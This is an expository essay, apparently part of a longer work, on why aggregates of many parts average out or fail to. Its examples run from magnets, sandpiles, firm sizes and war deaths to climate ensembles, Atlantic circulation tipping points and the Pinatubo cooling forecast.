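It would take roughly 40,000 joint observations of two parts to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. A *common shock*, a disturbance that hits many parts at once, can produce such a correlation. If a common shock accounts for 1% of the variance of each part, it accounts for 99.99% of the variance of the average of a million parts. Examples include a person leaning on the pinball table, a rise in interest rates for a country's borrowers, and a flaw shared by many copies of one AI model.

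How much correlation interferes with cancellation depends on the average correlation over all pairs of parts. Among a million parts, small groups that move together interfere little, because two parts chosen at random almost never belong to the same group.

A common shock makes a total vary more, but the total may still be easy to forecast. For example, a cold day raises heating demand in a million homes at once. Total demand varies far more than the 1/√N rule implies, yet a supplier who knows tomorrow's temperature can predict demand well.

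### Systems at a critical point

Parts can also become correlated by influencing their neighbours. The standard example is the *Ising model*, a simplified magnet in which each atom on a grid points either up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to align, while heat flips them at random. The aggregate is the magnetisation, the share of atoms pointing up minus the share pointing down. It is near zero in a hot magnet, but when the magnet cools below an exact *critical temperature*, most atoms come to point the same way. The physicist Lars Onsager calculated this temperature for a flat grid in 1944.

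Two quantities grow without limit as the magnet approaches that temperature. The *correlation length* is roughly the distance over which atoms tend to point the same way. The *susceptibility* measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field from outside. On a flat grid, a temperature ten times closer to the critical one makes the correlation length about 10 times longer and the susceptibility about 56 times larger. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 atoms, the known formulas give these figures:

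| Temperature | Correlation length, in atoms | Number of independent atoms whose average would be equally steady |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the critical temperature | 0.9 | 300,000 |
| 10% above it | 6 | 16,000 |
| 1% above it | 57 | 320 |

Near the critical point, a million atoms therefore average out no better than a few hundred independent ones. The correlations that make the magnetisation harder to predict also make it easier to control with a weak field applied to the whole grid. From the top row of the table to the bottom, its random fluctuations become about 30 times larger, while its response to such a field becomes more than a thousand times larger.

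Below the critical temperature, the size of the magnetisation is predictable but its direction is not. At 10% below that temperature, about 95% of the atoms in a settled magnet point the same way, and that direction is as likely to be up as down. A weak field applied while the magnet cools can determine the direction.

A magnet reaches its critical point only if somebody sets the temperature precisely. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical point without such adjustment, and called this *self-organised criticality*. Their example was a sandpile on a square grid. Grains land one at a time on random squares. Whenever a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains that cross the edge fall off.

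The pile grows until grains leave, on average, as fast as they arrive. After that, more than half of the new grains topple nothing, while a few set off avalanches across much of the grid. On a 100-by-100 grid, each new grain causes more than 350 topplings on average. Mathematicians can calculate this average exactly, because every grain must eventually reach an edge. But to predict what the next grain will do, a forecaster must know where it will land and how many grains are on each of the surrounding squares.

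The evidence is weak for Bak's later, broader claim that self-organised criticality explains earthquakes, mass extinctions and stock-market crashes. Real sand slides in large, fairly regular avalanches, unlike the sand in the model. In a 1996 experiment with rice, long grains behaved as Bak predicted but rounder ones did not. The same pattern of avalanche sizes can also arise in systems that are nowhere near a critical point, so finding it in data is weak evidence that a system is critical. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) reviews the controversies over the idea. Critical points exist in magnets and fluids, but it is often hard to tell whether a natural system is near a threshold, as with the Atlantic circulation that helps keep Europe warm.

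Bak and colleagues also applied the idea to economies. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, objects that their model produces more extreme fluctuations than real economies do, and offers an explanation based on firm sizes.

### Large firms and national output

If a country had a million equal firms, and each firm's output varied independently by 12% a year, the 1/√N rule implies that national output would vary by only 0.012%. Actual output varies by 1 or 2%. Most economists therefore used to assume that events at individual firms cancel out, and that recessions must come from common shocks.

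Gabaix points out that firms differ greatly in size. In US census data, the distribution of firm sizes has a tail exponent of about 1.06. If all firms are equally volatile and independent, the variation in national output is σh, where σ is the variation of one firm and h is the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares of output. For a million equal firms, h is 0.1%. For a million firms whose sizes have a tail exponent of 1, simulations give a typical h of 12%, so if σ is also about 12%, national output varies by about 1.4%. Adding firms reduces this variation very slowly, because h shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms. Going from a million firms to a trillion would only halve h.

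To test this, Gabaix took the 100 largest US firms in each year from 1951 to 2008, excluding oil, energy and finance. He measured how much faster or slower each firm's sales per worker grew than the group's average, weighted the differences by the firms' sales, and added them up. This sum accounted for about a third of the variation in national output growth, with estimates ranging from about a quarter to a half depending on the method.

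One of Gabaix's examples is the ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. The company's sales fell by 31% that year, and he estimates that this directly reduced national output by 0.5%. Growth was 3 percentage points below its average, so the direct effect explains about a sixth of the shortfall. Including effects on the rest of the economy, he attributes up to half of the shortfall to General Motors.

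The test's main weakness is that causation could run the other way. If some large firms are especially sensitive to booms and recessions, those firms will seem to cause them. Gabaix tried to remove such effects by subtracting industry averages, but he calls his results provisional.

The correlations between firms also leave open whether giant firms cause business cycles. Among the top 100 firms, growth in sales per worker had an average correlation of only 0.023, which Gabaix takes as evidence that most of the variation is specific to each firm. That is true of a single firm, but by the formula for correlated parts, a correlation of 0.023 would make the average of any number of equal firms vary by at least 1.8% a year, enough to produce business cycles without giant firms. But the correlation could itself come from large firms, because a shock to one spreads to its suppliers and customers.

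Later work has reduced the estimate. In *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship*, Yeh (2025) used data on all US employers and found that large firms are much less volatile than small ones. After allowing for this, Yeh estimates that shocks to individual firms explain at least 15% of US fluctuations. Many earlier estimates used data that covered only firms listed on the stock market and included their foreign sales, as Yeh (2021) explains in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* In *Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2018) accept that large firms matter, but attribute the effect to swings in how much these firms invest rather than to changes in their productivity.

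A firm or industry can also matter because many others depend on it. In 2008 the head of Ford asked the US Senate to rescue Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler, because their collapse would have ruined suppliers that Ford needed too. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out when such links prevent shocks from cancelling. If one industry supplies all the others, its shocks never average out, however many industries there are. But links alone do not prevent cancelling. If industries form a ring, each supplying only the next, their shocks cancel about as fast as those of unconnected industries, provided that bought-in supplies are not too large a part of production. Shocks cancel more slowly when the rest of the economy depends much more on some industries than on others.

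Acemoglu and colleagues then examined US records of purchases among 417 to 529 industries from 1972 to 2002. They measured how important each industry was as a supplier to other major suppliers, and found that this measure had a tail exponent of about 1.18. If that pattern continues at finer levels of detail, the variation in output cannot shrink faster than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of industries. They estimated that a typical industry's productivity varies by 5.8% and that the whole economy has about 2,300 industries. National output would then vary by only 0.1% under the ordinary rule, but by 1.8% at the slower rate, which is close to the real figure. They call this calculation "merely suggestive", and it rests on a bound rather than a direct estimate.

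Both theories assume that the economy finishes adjusting to one set of shocks before the next arrives. Mandel and Veetil (2026) dropped this assumption in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*. In their model, the effects of a good year at one large firm are still spreading when a bad year begins, so the effects of the two years partly cancel. On a reconstructed network of US firms, this made output vary only about a tenth as much as in the older type of calculation. They conclude that shocks to individual firms explain very little of the business cycle.

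That result depends on the model, though. In some earlier models where unsold goods can pile up, slow adjustment makes the fluctuations larger. The results differ partly because those studies measured the level of output, while Mandel and Veetil measured its growth. Their simulation also doesn't explain why Gabaix found such a strong link in the actual records. Individual firms could therefore account for anywhere from very little of the business cycle to about a third of it, or more. The rest presumably comes from common shocks.

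The simple calculation with equal, independent firms was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, yet national output usually changes by only a few per cent a year. An aggregate can therefore be fairly steady even when details cancel more slowly than the 1/√N rule predicts.

### The sizes of wars

Wars are a much more extreme case. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, nearly five times as many as all 38 wars between states since 1946 combined. One more war of that size would raise the average since 1946 from about 93,000 deaths per war to more than 500,000.

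For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the data fit a Pareto distribution. Clauset and colleagues report an exponent of 1.53 for the probability density, which makes α about 0.53 in the notation used here. A rough check supports this reading. About 50 of the wars are above that size, and the largest of 50 should kill around 11 million people if α is 0.53, but only about 90,000 if α is 1.53. Because α is well below 1, the average size of past wars is almost no guide to the average size of future ones.

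The heavy tail seems to come from escalation. Clauset and colleagues compared battle deaths in successive years of the same conflict, mostly in civil wars, and found that a tenfold increase was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. Because each year's deaths are a multiple of the previous year's, a few increases in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. When they used this pattern to forecast the final size of civil wars, the range was extremely wide.

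Such data make it very hard to tell whether war is becoming less deadly. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run, and that the absence of war between great powers since the mid-20th century is part of that decline. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb studied two thousand years of conflicts and found no trend in the time between very large ones. They argue that a few quiet decades are poor evidence of a decline when the largest wars are so rare. In 2018 Clauset estimated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

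Pinker's defenders can reply that he acknowledges in his book that war sizes have a heavy tail and that another great war is possible. He also bases his case on possible causes of peace, such as trade and democracy, and on many other kinds of violence. There is also some statistical support for a change. In 2020, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård analysed the sizes of 95 wars between states, including the smaller ones, and found that the distribution probably shifted towards less deadly wars around 1950.

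The two sides partly answer different questions. The typical war may have become smaller even though the records are too short to show whether the risk of an enormous one has changed. Clauset notes in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that opposing trends could also be hiding a real change, so the absence of a visible trend does not rule one out. In 2025 Clauset and colleagues still described claims of a lasting decline as controversial.

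### Wide forecasts and unknown odds

We can forecast how many wars between states will start, but we can't make a comparable forecast of how many people they will kill. The 95 past wars began at a rate of about one every two years. If wars start independently and that rate continues, about 26 more will start in the next 50 years, with a typical error of 5.

We may still be able to estimate the odds. If the distribution has not changed since 1823, a war that passes 7,000 battle deaths has roughly a 1 to 3% chance of becoming as deadly as the Second World War. With about 28 wars of that size per century, the chance of at least one becoming that deadly in the next hundred years is about 24% to 55%. This range is very wide, but a government could use it to decide how much to spend on prevention, just as an insurer can set prices without knowing which houses will burn down.

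But if the distribution changed around 1950, those odds are wrong, and there have been too few large wars since then to calculate new ones. A sandpile model with fixed rules doesn't have this problem. Its avalanches vary enormously in size, but anyone can run the model a million times to learn how often each size occurs.

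## Simulations that rerun the same climate with tiny changes

The Earth's climate has run only once, so climate researchers rerun it in simulations. They use a method from weather forecasting, starting each run from slightly different conditions, but they simulate whole centuries. They call each set of runs an *ensemble*. The average of the runs estimates the *forced response*, the change in the climate's statistics caused by outside conditions such as greenhouse gases. The runs differ because of *internal variability*, the changes that the climate produces by itself.

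### Lorenz's two kinds of climate prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the *first kind* concerns the order of events and answers questions like "Will the next century be colder than this one?" A prediction of the *second kind* concerns how the climate's statistics depend on a condition and answers questions like "How would the climate differ if the air held twice as much carbon dioxide?" This second kind doesn't specify which years will be warm or whether the carbon dioxide will double.

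Averaging alone does not make the order of events predictable. Apart from its daily and yearly cycles, the weather never exactly repeats, and Lorenz noted that forecasts of any such series must eventually fail. A ten-year average doesn't repeat either, so forecasts of it must also fail, though perhaps much later. He suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

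Slow parts of the system can extend these limits. Sea surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it, so a forecaster who knows where the sea is unusually warm may be able to predict something about the coming season. Ice sheets change even more slowly. Lorenz remarked that we can almost certainly make one correct climate forecast for a century ahead, which is that the next ice age will not have begun.

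Predictions of the second kind depend on how many sets of long-run statistics a system can have under fixed conditions. Lorenz described three possibilities:

- A *transitive* system has only one set of long-run statistics, wherever it starts.
- An *intransitive* system has two or more, and its starting state decides which one prevails forever.
- An *almost intransitive* system has one set in the very long run, but it spends long periods in regimes with quite different statistics.

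Laboratory experiments with fluid in a rotating dishpan have produced both transitive and intransitive behaviour. Lorenz did not know which class the real climate belongs to. One conjecture was that the climate is almost intransitive, with ice ages and the warm periods between them as its two regimes.

He then concluded that the easier the climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If a climate switches between two regimes, each lasting about a thousand years, someone who knows the present regime can forecast much of the next century. But a researcher who simulates one century with today's carbon dioxide and another with twice as much may see only one regime in each, and could mistake a switch between regimes for an effect of the gas. To avoid this, the simulations would have to cover many switches. In 1975 the large models ran at most about a hundred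 times faster than real time, so simulating ten thousand years would have taken a century.

### Thirty versions of one century

Forty years later, computers were fast enough to run a detailed model many times. Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, simulated the years from 1920 to 2100 thirty times with one model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. Every run had the same greenhouse gases and other outside conditions, which followed the historical record until 2005 and then a high-emissions scenario. Twenty-eight of the runs started from the same conditions as the first, except that air temperatures on 1 January 1920 differed by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree (10⁻¹⁴ °C). For technical reasons, one other run started with ocean temperatures that were off by one day.

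Within weeks, the weather in the thirty runs had nothing in common beyond the season. Yet by 2100 the world had warmed by about 5 °C in every run, and the amount of warming varied by only 0.4 °C. Regional trends over a few decades were far less alike:

| Winter temperature trend | In one run | In another run |
|---|---|---|
| US East Coast, 1979–2012 | 3 °C warmer | 3 °C cooler |
| Much of Eurasia, 1979–2012 | 3 °C warmer | nearly 2 °C cooler |
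| Part of Asia, 2013–2046 | 6 °C warmer | 3 °C cooler |

A regional average is also an aggregate, since it covers thousands of days of weather across a large area. But winds can keep one region warm while keeping another cold, and these differences partly cancel in the global average but not in a regional one. The length of time also matters, because greenhouse warming builds up from decade to decade, while most internal variability eventually reverses.

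Over short periods, even the global average is hard to forecast. Kay and colleagues also ran the model for more than a thousand years with the conditions of 1850 held constant. Its global temperature had no long-term trend, but it rose or fell by as much as 0.2 °C per decade over some 20-year periods and 0.4 °C per decade over some 10-year periods. This is relevant to a dispute about the real climate, whose surface warmed unusually slowly for some years after the mid-1990s. Several of the simulated climates did the same, even though they warmed strongly over the whole period. In the runs for the middle of this century, greenhouse warming is so fast that no 10-year or 20-year period shows global cooling.

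The size of the internal variability was predictable. Kay and colleagues mapped how much the 34-year winter trends varied under the conditions of 1850, the recent past and the near future, and the three maps were almost the same. A planner on the US East Coast can therefore use the ensemble to learn how wide a range of trends to prepare for, but not which trend the region will get.

All thirty runs began with essentially the same ocean, which is a weakness of the experiment. Deser and colleagues (2025) examined a newer ensemble of 100 runs, which included 20 runs from each of four starting states of the Atlantic. The starting state affected the North Atlantic for four to five decades. It also affected part of the Southern Ocean, but only from about 35 years after the start, and nobody has fully explained the delay. This is predictability of Lorenz's first kind. Thirty runs from a single ocean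 state could therefore misrepresent the North Atlantic's statistics for several decades, as Lorenz warned. In most places, however, after the second decade, large differences at the start produced no more variation between runs than tiny ones did, so sharing one ocean state probably matters little for the results later in the century.

### Ten runs with two outcomes

The Atlantic Ocean carries warm, salty water north near the surface. There it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Oceanographers call this the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation and measure its strength as a total flow, currently about 17 million cubic metres of water per second. This total is not necessarily steady, even though it sums the motion of so many water molecules.

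In *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (2022), Romanou, Rind and colleagues ran a NASA climate model ten times under a scenario of moderate emissions, with identical outside conditions in every run. After 400 simulated years, the Atlantic overturning circulation was strong in eight runs and had collapsed in two. The researchers did not add fresh water to the ocean, as earlier experiments had often done to cause a collapse. They attribute the split to chance differences in how sea ice moved and melted in the Irminger Sea, near Greenland, after the growth in greenhouse gases slowed towards the end of this century.

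Differences in the sea ice did not cancel out, because the circulation reinforces itself. A strong flow brings salt north, which makes the water there denser and helps it sink. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, less water sinks, and the flow weakens further. This feedback makes the ocean's many parts change together, so their changes do not average out.

An ensemble can still be used to estimate the probability of a collapse, but ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, note that two collapses in ten runs suggest a probability of 20% with a large uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true probability is about 3% to 56%. They are developing a method that needs less computing than adding runs. It scores each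 run by how far it has progressed towards a collapse, discards the runs with the lowest scores, and replaces them with copies of the others, which then continue along new random paths. It then corrects for this selection to estimate the probability. So far they have tested the method on a simplified ocean model.

### On the ridge between two climates

The strong and weak circulations are like two valleys with a ridge between them. A ball in either valley rolls back after a small push, but a ball on the ridge can end up on either side. The *edge state* corresponds to the lowest pass on that ridge. It is a possible climate, but it is unstable because almost any disturbance eventually pushes the system away from it.

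An ordinary simulation never settles there, so researchers have to search for it. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2026), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, did this in a fairly simple climate model with about 100,000 variables:

1. They took one starting state that led to a strong circulation and another that led to a weak one.
2. They blended the two in different proportions and ran the model from each blend, to find two very similar blends with opposite outcomes. The ridge had to lie between them.
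3. They ran the model from both blends until the circulations moved apart, then blended the new states and repeated the search.

The resulting path stayed close to the ridge for 1,400 years, and finding it required simulating about 70,000 years in total. The circulation along this path strengthened and weakened in cycles of about 120 years. The strength of the flow is therefore not a closed summary, because a value halfway between strong and weak could belong to a climate on the ridge or to one already on its way down, and these have different futures. Börner and colleagues could tell such cases apart much better with three measurements of how salt is distributed in the Atlantic.

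They also found that extra carbon dioxide can remove one of the valleys. At 360 parts per million, the level of 1995, the model's circulation could stay strong or weak indefinitely. By 460 parts per million, the strong state had apparently merged with the edge state and was no longer permanent. In eleven runs with nearly identical starts and constant carbon dioxide, the circulation took at least about 400 years to collapse, and in two of them it had still not collapsed after 7,000. The final outcome was probably the same in all eleven, so a prediction of the very long-run statistics would have been right, but it would not have helped anyone who needed to know about the next thousand years.

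The model's circulation stayed strong under low emissions and collapsed in every run under high emissions. It was unpredictable only under moderate emissions, where some runs kept a strong circulation and others lost it. As a result, global warming differed by up to 1 °C between those runs, more than twice the spread in the thirty runs by Kay and colleagues.

Börner and colleagues caution that these results are not forecasts. Their model simplifies sea ice and the sinking of water, which are both central to the collapse, and nobody knows whether the real ocean has such an edge state. The more detailed NASA model provides some support, because its runs diverged at salt distributions similar to that of the simpler model's edge state. However, at least one of the NASA model's two collapsed runs eventually recovered, so its weak circulation may be a temporary state lasting several centuries rather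 than a second permanent one.

### What early-warning signs can do

A system that is about to lose its stability often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, just as a ball in a shallow valley returns slowly after a push. Its fluctuations therefore become larger and last longer. Several research groups have looked for these signs in climate records, and some have reported them for the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. The method is attractive because it seems to need no accurate model of the system.

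Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, explains why such signs are hard to use:

- The theory assumes that conditions change slowly. When they change quickly, the signs may appear only after the system has passed the threshold.
- Not every quantity shows them. In several models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation gives no warning of its own collapse.
- Two nearly identical runs can show the same signs even though only one of them goes on to collapse.
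- The signs don't reveal what comes next. The ocean may have several alternative states, and the change could be a minor rearrangement.

Lohmann calls the last problem a catch-22 because researchers need a detailed model of the system to find out what a warning means, and they had hoped to do without such a model. Unlike with earthquakes, they also can't check the method against many past cases.

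The signs are more useful in combination with other evidence. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (2024) proposes using a model's edge state to decide what to measure, because large random fluctuations tend to carry the system towards it. In the model that Börner and colleagues used, the deep North Atlantic is less salty in the edge state than in either stable state, and saltiest after a collapse. The deep water could therefore become less salty at the start of a collapse, even though it would end up saltier. Lohmann would count a pattern in real measurements as evidence of an approaching collapse if both a good model and the known feedbacks implied it. But it would still be weak evidence of when the collapse would happen.

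### Small errors in the equations

An ensemble deals with uncertainty about the starting state, but all its runs use the same equations, which are never exactly right. The statistician Leonard Smith and the philosopher Roman Frigg have argued that this is a more serious problem than chaos. *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, by Thompson and Smith, describes the problem as sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure. The name "hawkmoth effect" plays on the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state.

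*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value will be 4r(1 − r). The true value is 90% of that figure plus 10% of (16/5)r(1 − 2r² + r³). The two rules are so similar that a forecast one week ahead is never wrong by more than 0.005.

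Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one and ran each one forward under both rules. After four weeks, the two groups of results still overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks, they hardly overlapped, so the forecaster thought the real outcomes very unlikely. When they repeated the test 2,048 times with different starting values, the eight-week forecasts were roughly right only about a quarter of the time.

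Errors in this system double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to more than half the full range in seven weeks. The starting values were so close together that the forecast was still narrow by then, but it was centred on the wrong values. Frigg and colleagues also simulated casinos that set their odds using the shorter, four-week forecasts. Each casino started with a million pounds, but most went bankrupt within a few rounds and all did within 40.

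This objection is strong against trusting an ensemble merely because it produces probabilities, but weaker against forecasts of long-run statistics. By week 32 the two groups of results had spread out and looked alike again. To a first approximation, the pond's long-run average is 0.4975 under the true rule and 0.5 under the forecaster's, so someone who cared only about the average catch over many years would lose almost nothing by using the forecaster's rule. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that the results become similar again, but reply that we can't count on this in other systems, where a small change to the equations might greatly change the long-run statistics.

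Frigg and colleagues also argued that the problem is probably widespread. A system is *structurally stable* if every sufficiently small change to its equations preserves its overall pattern of behaviour. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, so Frigg and colleagues want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model to show first that the model is structurally stable.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has disputed this with several co-authors, including William Goodwin. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives the most detailed mathematical reply. It points out that structural stability is an extremely strict standard. A system fails it if even one possible change alters the pattern, however small we require the changes to be. All the other changes might make no difference, and that one might have only a tiny effect on forecasts. Chaos is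 much worse, because almost every small error in the starting state grows large, and does so at a known rate, while the theorems about structural stability give no such rate. Models of the solar system also lack structural stability, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions very well.

Nabergall and colleagues accept that small differences between models sometimes matter greatly. When Hurricane Sandy was seven to ten days away in 2012, a European model correctly predicted that it would strike New York, while an American one predicted that it would stay out at sea. Climate models with similar descriptions of ocean mixing also differ on whether the Atlantic circulation will collapse. But climate modellers find that most small changes to their models have little effect on the simulated climate, so Nabergall and colleagues recommend judging each case on its own evidence. In *An ineffective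 antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith reject these criticisms, arguing that if a model is structurally unstable, any error in its structure limits in principle how well it can provide probabilities for decisions.

Nabergall and colleagues are more convincing about how common the problem is, since the theorems don't show that most slightly wrong models forecast badly. The climate ensembles also provide some direct evidence for their view. Kay and colleagues compared their thirty runs with single runs of 38 different models. In many regions, winter temperature trends over 34 years varied no more between the different models than between runs of the same one, so differences in the equations added little to the variation caused by chaos. This evidence is limited because many of the models share parts and could share mistakes. Frigg and Smith's worry is still justified for the Atlantic circulation,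 where the models disagree about the outcome itself.

### The real climate as one more run

Unlike observations, simulations can isolate the effect of a tiny difference at the start. When two runs have the same equations and greenhouse gases, only that difference can explain why the US East Coast warms in one and cools in the other.

The spread of 0.4 °C between runs measures how much chaos affects the model's global warming, but the runs' similarity is not evidence that 5 °C is the right amount. If the model represented clouds wrongly, all thirty runs could produce the same wrong result.

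One way to check a model is to treat the real climate as a thirty-first run. If the model were perfect, the real trend in a given place would be lower than all thirty simulated trends only about one time in 31. The observed global temperature trends fell within the simulated range, but the Southern Ocean and the eastern tropical Pacific had cooled more in recent decades than in any of the runs. Checking enough places will turn up a few such mismatches by chance. However, Kay and colleagues found that the Southern Ocean mismatch probably occurred because the model's ocean takes up too little heat there.

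Passing the test only weakly supports a model, because the simulated range is often so wide that quite different models would also pass. A stricter test needs an outside disturbance of known size and date, such as a large volcanic eruption, whose effect researchers can look for in the single real record.

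## Measured responses to a known push: volcanoes and greenhouse gases

Researchers have only one real climate record, and to measure the effect of an outside disturbance in it, they have to separate that effect from the changes the climate would have produced anyway. They can do this only if the disturbance is strong enough or lasts long enough.

### Splitting one record in two

The usual starting point is a simple equation:

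T(t) = F(t) + I(t).

T(t) is the average temperature of the Earth's surface in year t, F(t) is the forced response and I(t) is the internal variability. Thermometers measure only T. In *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026) estimated F by averaging simulations from 44 climate models. If each simulation's internal variability is typically about 0.1 °C, averaging reduces it to about 0.015 °C by the 1/√N rule. Because the models may respond too strongly or too weakly, they scaled this average to fit the measured record. They then subtracted the scaled average from T to estimate I.

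El Niño is the largest part of I from one year to the next. It is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and raises the global average temperature.

The equation treats the two parts as separate, which is only roughly true, since greenhouse warming may change El Niño. Mankovich, Gavrilov and Camps-Valls (2026) point out in *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* that no rigorous definition of the forced response works for every nonlinear system. The usual definition, the average of a large ensemble, can miss changes in extremes. If greenhouse gases made hot years hotter and cold years colder by the same amount, the average would not change, and the whole effect would count as internal variability.

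### How long a small push takes to stand out

Suppose an outside influence warms the world by the same small amount every year, while internal variability shifts the temperature up or down by typically 0.1 °C. If these variations were independent from year to year, the slope of a straight line fitted to n years would have a typical error of about √12 × 0.1/n^1.5 °C per year. The error falls quickly as the record gets longer, because a longer record contains more years and covers more of the trend.

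But warm years tend to come in a row. Mann and colleagues found that about half of any departure from the forced temperature survives into the next year, which makes the error √3 times larger, or about 0.6/n^1.5 °C per year. A common standard is that a trend stands out once it is twice its typical error:

| Steady warming per decade | Years until it stands out | Total warming by then |
|---|---|---|
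| 0.2 °C | 15 | 0.31 °C |
| 0.1 °C | 24 | 0.24 °C |
| 0.05 °C | 39 | 0.19 °C |
| 0.02 °C | 71 | 0.14 °C |
| 0.01 °C | 113 | 0.11 °C |

The trend in the top row is roughly the pace of recent decades, so ten years without warming would be weak evidence that warming had stopped. A push that is ten times weaker takes less than five times as long to detect. In a region where internal variability is five times larger, a trend of 0.2 °C per decade would take about 45 years to detect. Leith (1978) called this kind of variability "climate noise" in *Predictability of climate* and warned that it can often hide the signal from an outside disturbance.

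These waiting times are probably too short for the real climate, because the calculation leaves out internal changes that last for decades.

### What spontaneous fluctuations reveal

*Stochastic climate models* (Hasselmann, 1976) showed that ordinary weather is enough to make the climate vary, even when nothing outside it changes. The atmosphere changes within days, whereas oceans, ice sheets and vegetation take months, years or longer. These slow parts accumulate the random pushes they receive from the weather, much as a speck of dust in water drifts because molecules keep striking it. Before 1976, researchers had mostly looked for outside causes, such as the sun, or for feedbacks strong enough to flip the climate from one state to another.

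Hasselmann could calculate the statistics of this drift from only the weather's average effect and the strength and persistence of its fluctuations, without the details of each storm. For sea surface temperature, a few weeks of data are normally enough to estimate the fluctuations. This works because the weather changes much faster than the sea.

Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of time, but it would still grow forever if nothing opposed it. Hasselmann estimated that, without a restoring force, ice cover would change within about a century by as much as it does in an ice age. Since it doesn't, some feedback must pull the climate back towards normal. This feedback also makes the climate slightly predictable, because a forecaster can expect an unusually warm sea to cool. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, the best such forecasts reach only about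 0.5, since random errors build up about as fast as the predictable change. This limit applies to forecasts of I, and forecasts of F can do much better.

The same restoring force also governs the response to an outside push. Let x be the departure of this year's temperature from normal, and suppose that

next year's x = ρx + random weather + outside push,

where ρ is the fraction of a departure that survives for a year. With ρ = 0.5, the link takes three steps:

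1. Leave the system alone and wait for a year that happens to be 0.1 °C too warm. The next three years will be, on average, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 °C too warm.
2. Now push the temperature up once by 0.1 °C. The average effect fades in exactly the same way, because the equation makes no distinction between a push from outside and one from the weather.
3. Repeat the push every year. The remains of all the past pushes add up to 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2 °C. For any ρ below 1, the final response is 1/(1 − ρ) times the yearly push.

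Someone who has only observed the undisturbed system can therefore calculate how it will respond to an untried push. This is the simplest case of the *fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, which Leith introduced to climate science in 1975, according to *A fusion of concepts* (2026). The general theorem expresses the average response to a weak push in terms of correlations in the undisturbed system.

The theorem gives a reason to expect predictable responses even from chaotic systems, but only when the push is weak. In *Work probability distribution of weakly driven process in overdamped dynamics* (2025), which studies a much simpler system than the climate, the rule fails once the push changes the controlling quantity by more than about a tenth. There is no reason to expect the same figure in other systems. Climate researchers now usually simulate a disturbance directly, partly because simulations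 also work for strong pushes.

The rule also breaks down near a threshold. As ρ approaches 1, the system takes ever longer to recover and 1/(1 − ρ) grows without limit, so even a tiny push no longer counts as weak. *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (2026) states that one aim of the theory is to find the conditions under which such responses diverge. And if a system has several regimes, measuring its fluctuations in one may give no information about the others.

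Even in a system that obeys the rule, the fluctuations must come from an undisturbed period. When Mann and colleagues calculated ρ without first removing the forced warming from the temperature record, they got 0.94 instead of about 0.5. In the simple equation, that would raise the predicted response from 2 times the yearly push to about 17 times. A single series of yearly temperatures also can't predict greenhouse warming, because El Niño causes most of its fluctuations, and these carry little information about how the deep ocean takes up heat over centuries.

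### The Pinatubo forecast

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided a more direct test. Shortly before 1991, the NASA climate modellers Hansen, Lacis and Ruedy had forecast in *Comparison of Solar and Other Influences on Long-Term Climate* that the world would probably warm rapidly in the early 1990s. The eruption then put an enormous cloud of sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it formed droplets that reflected sunlight back into space.

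The earlier forecast included only disturbances known at the time, so Hansen, Lacis and colleagues had to make a new one after Mount Pinatubo erupted. Their 1992 paper, *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, assumed that the cloud would block nearly twice as much light as the one from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that had erupted in 1982. It predicted that the cooling would overwhelm both greenhouse warming and an El Niño that seemed to be developing. In June 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *\`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* noted that this forecast could be checked within a year or two, whereas forecasts of greenhouse warming would take many years to check.

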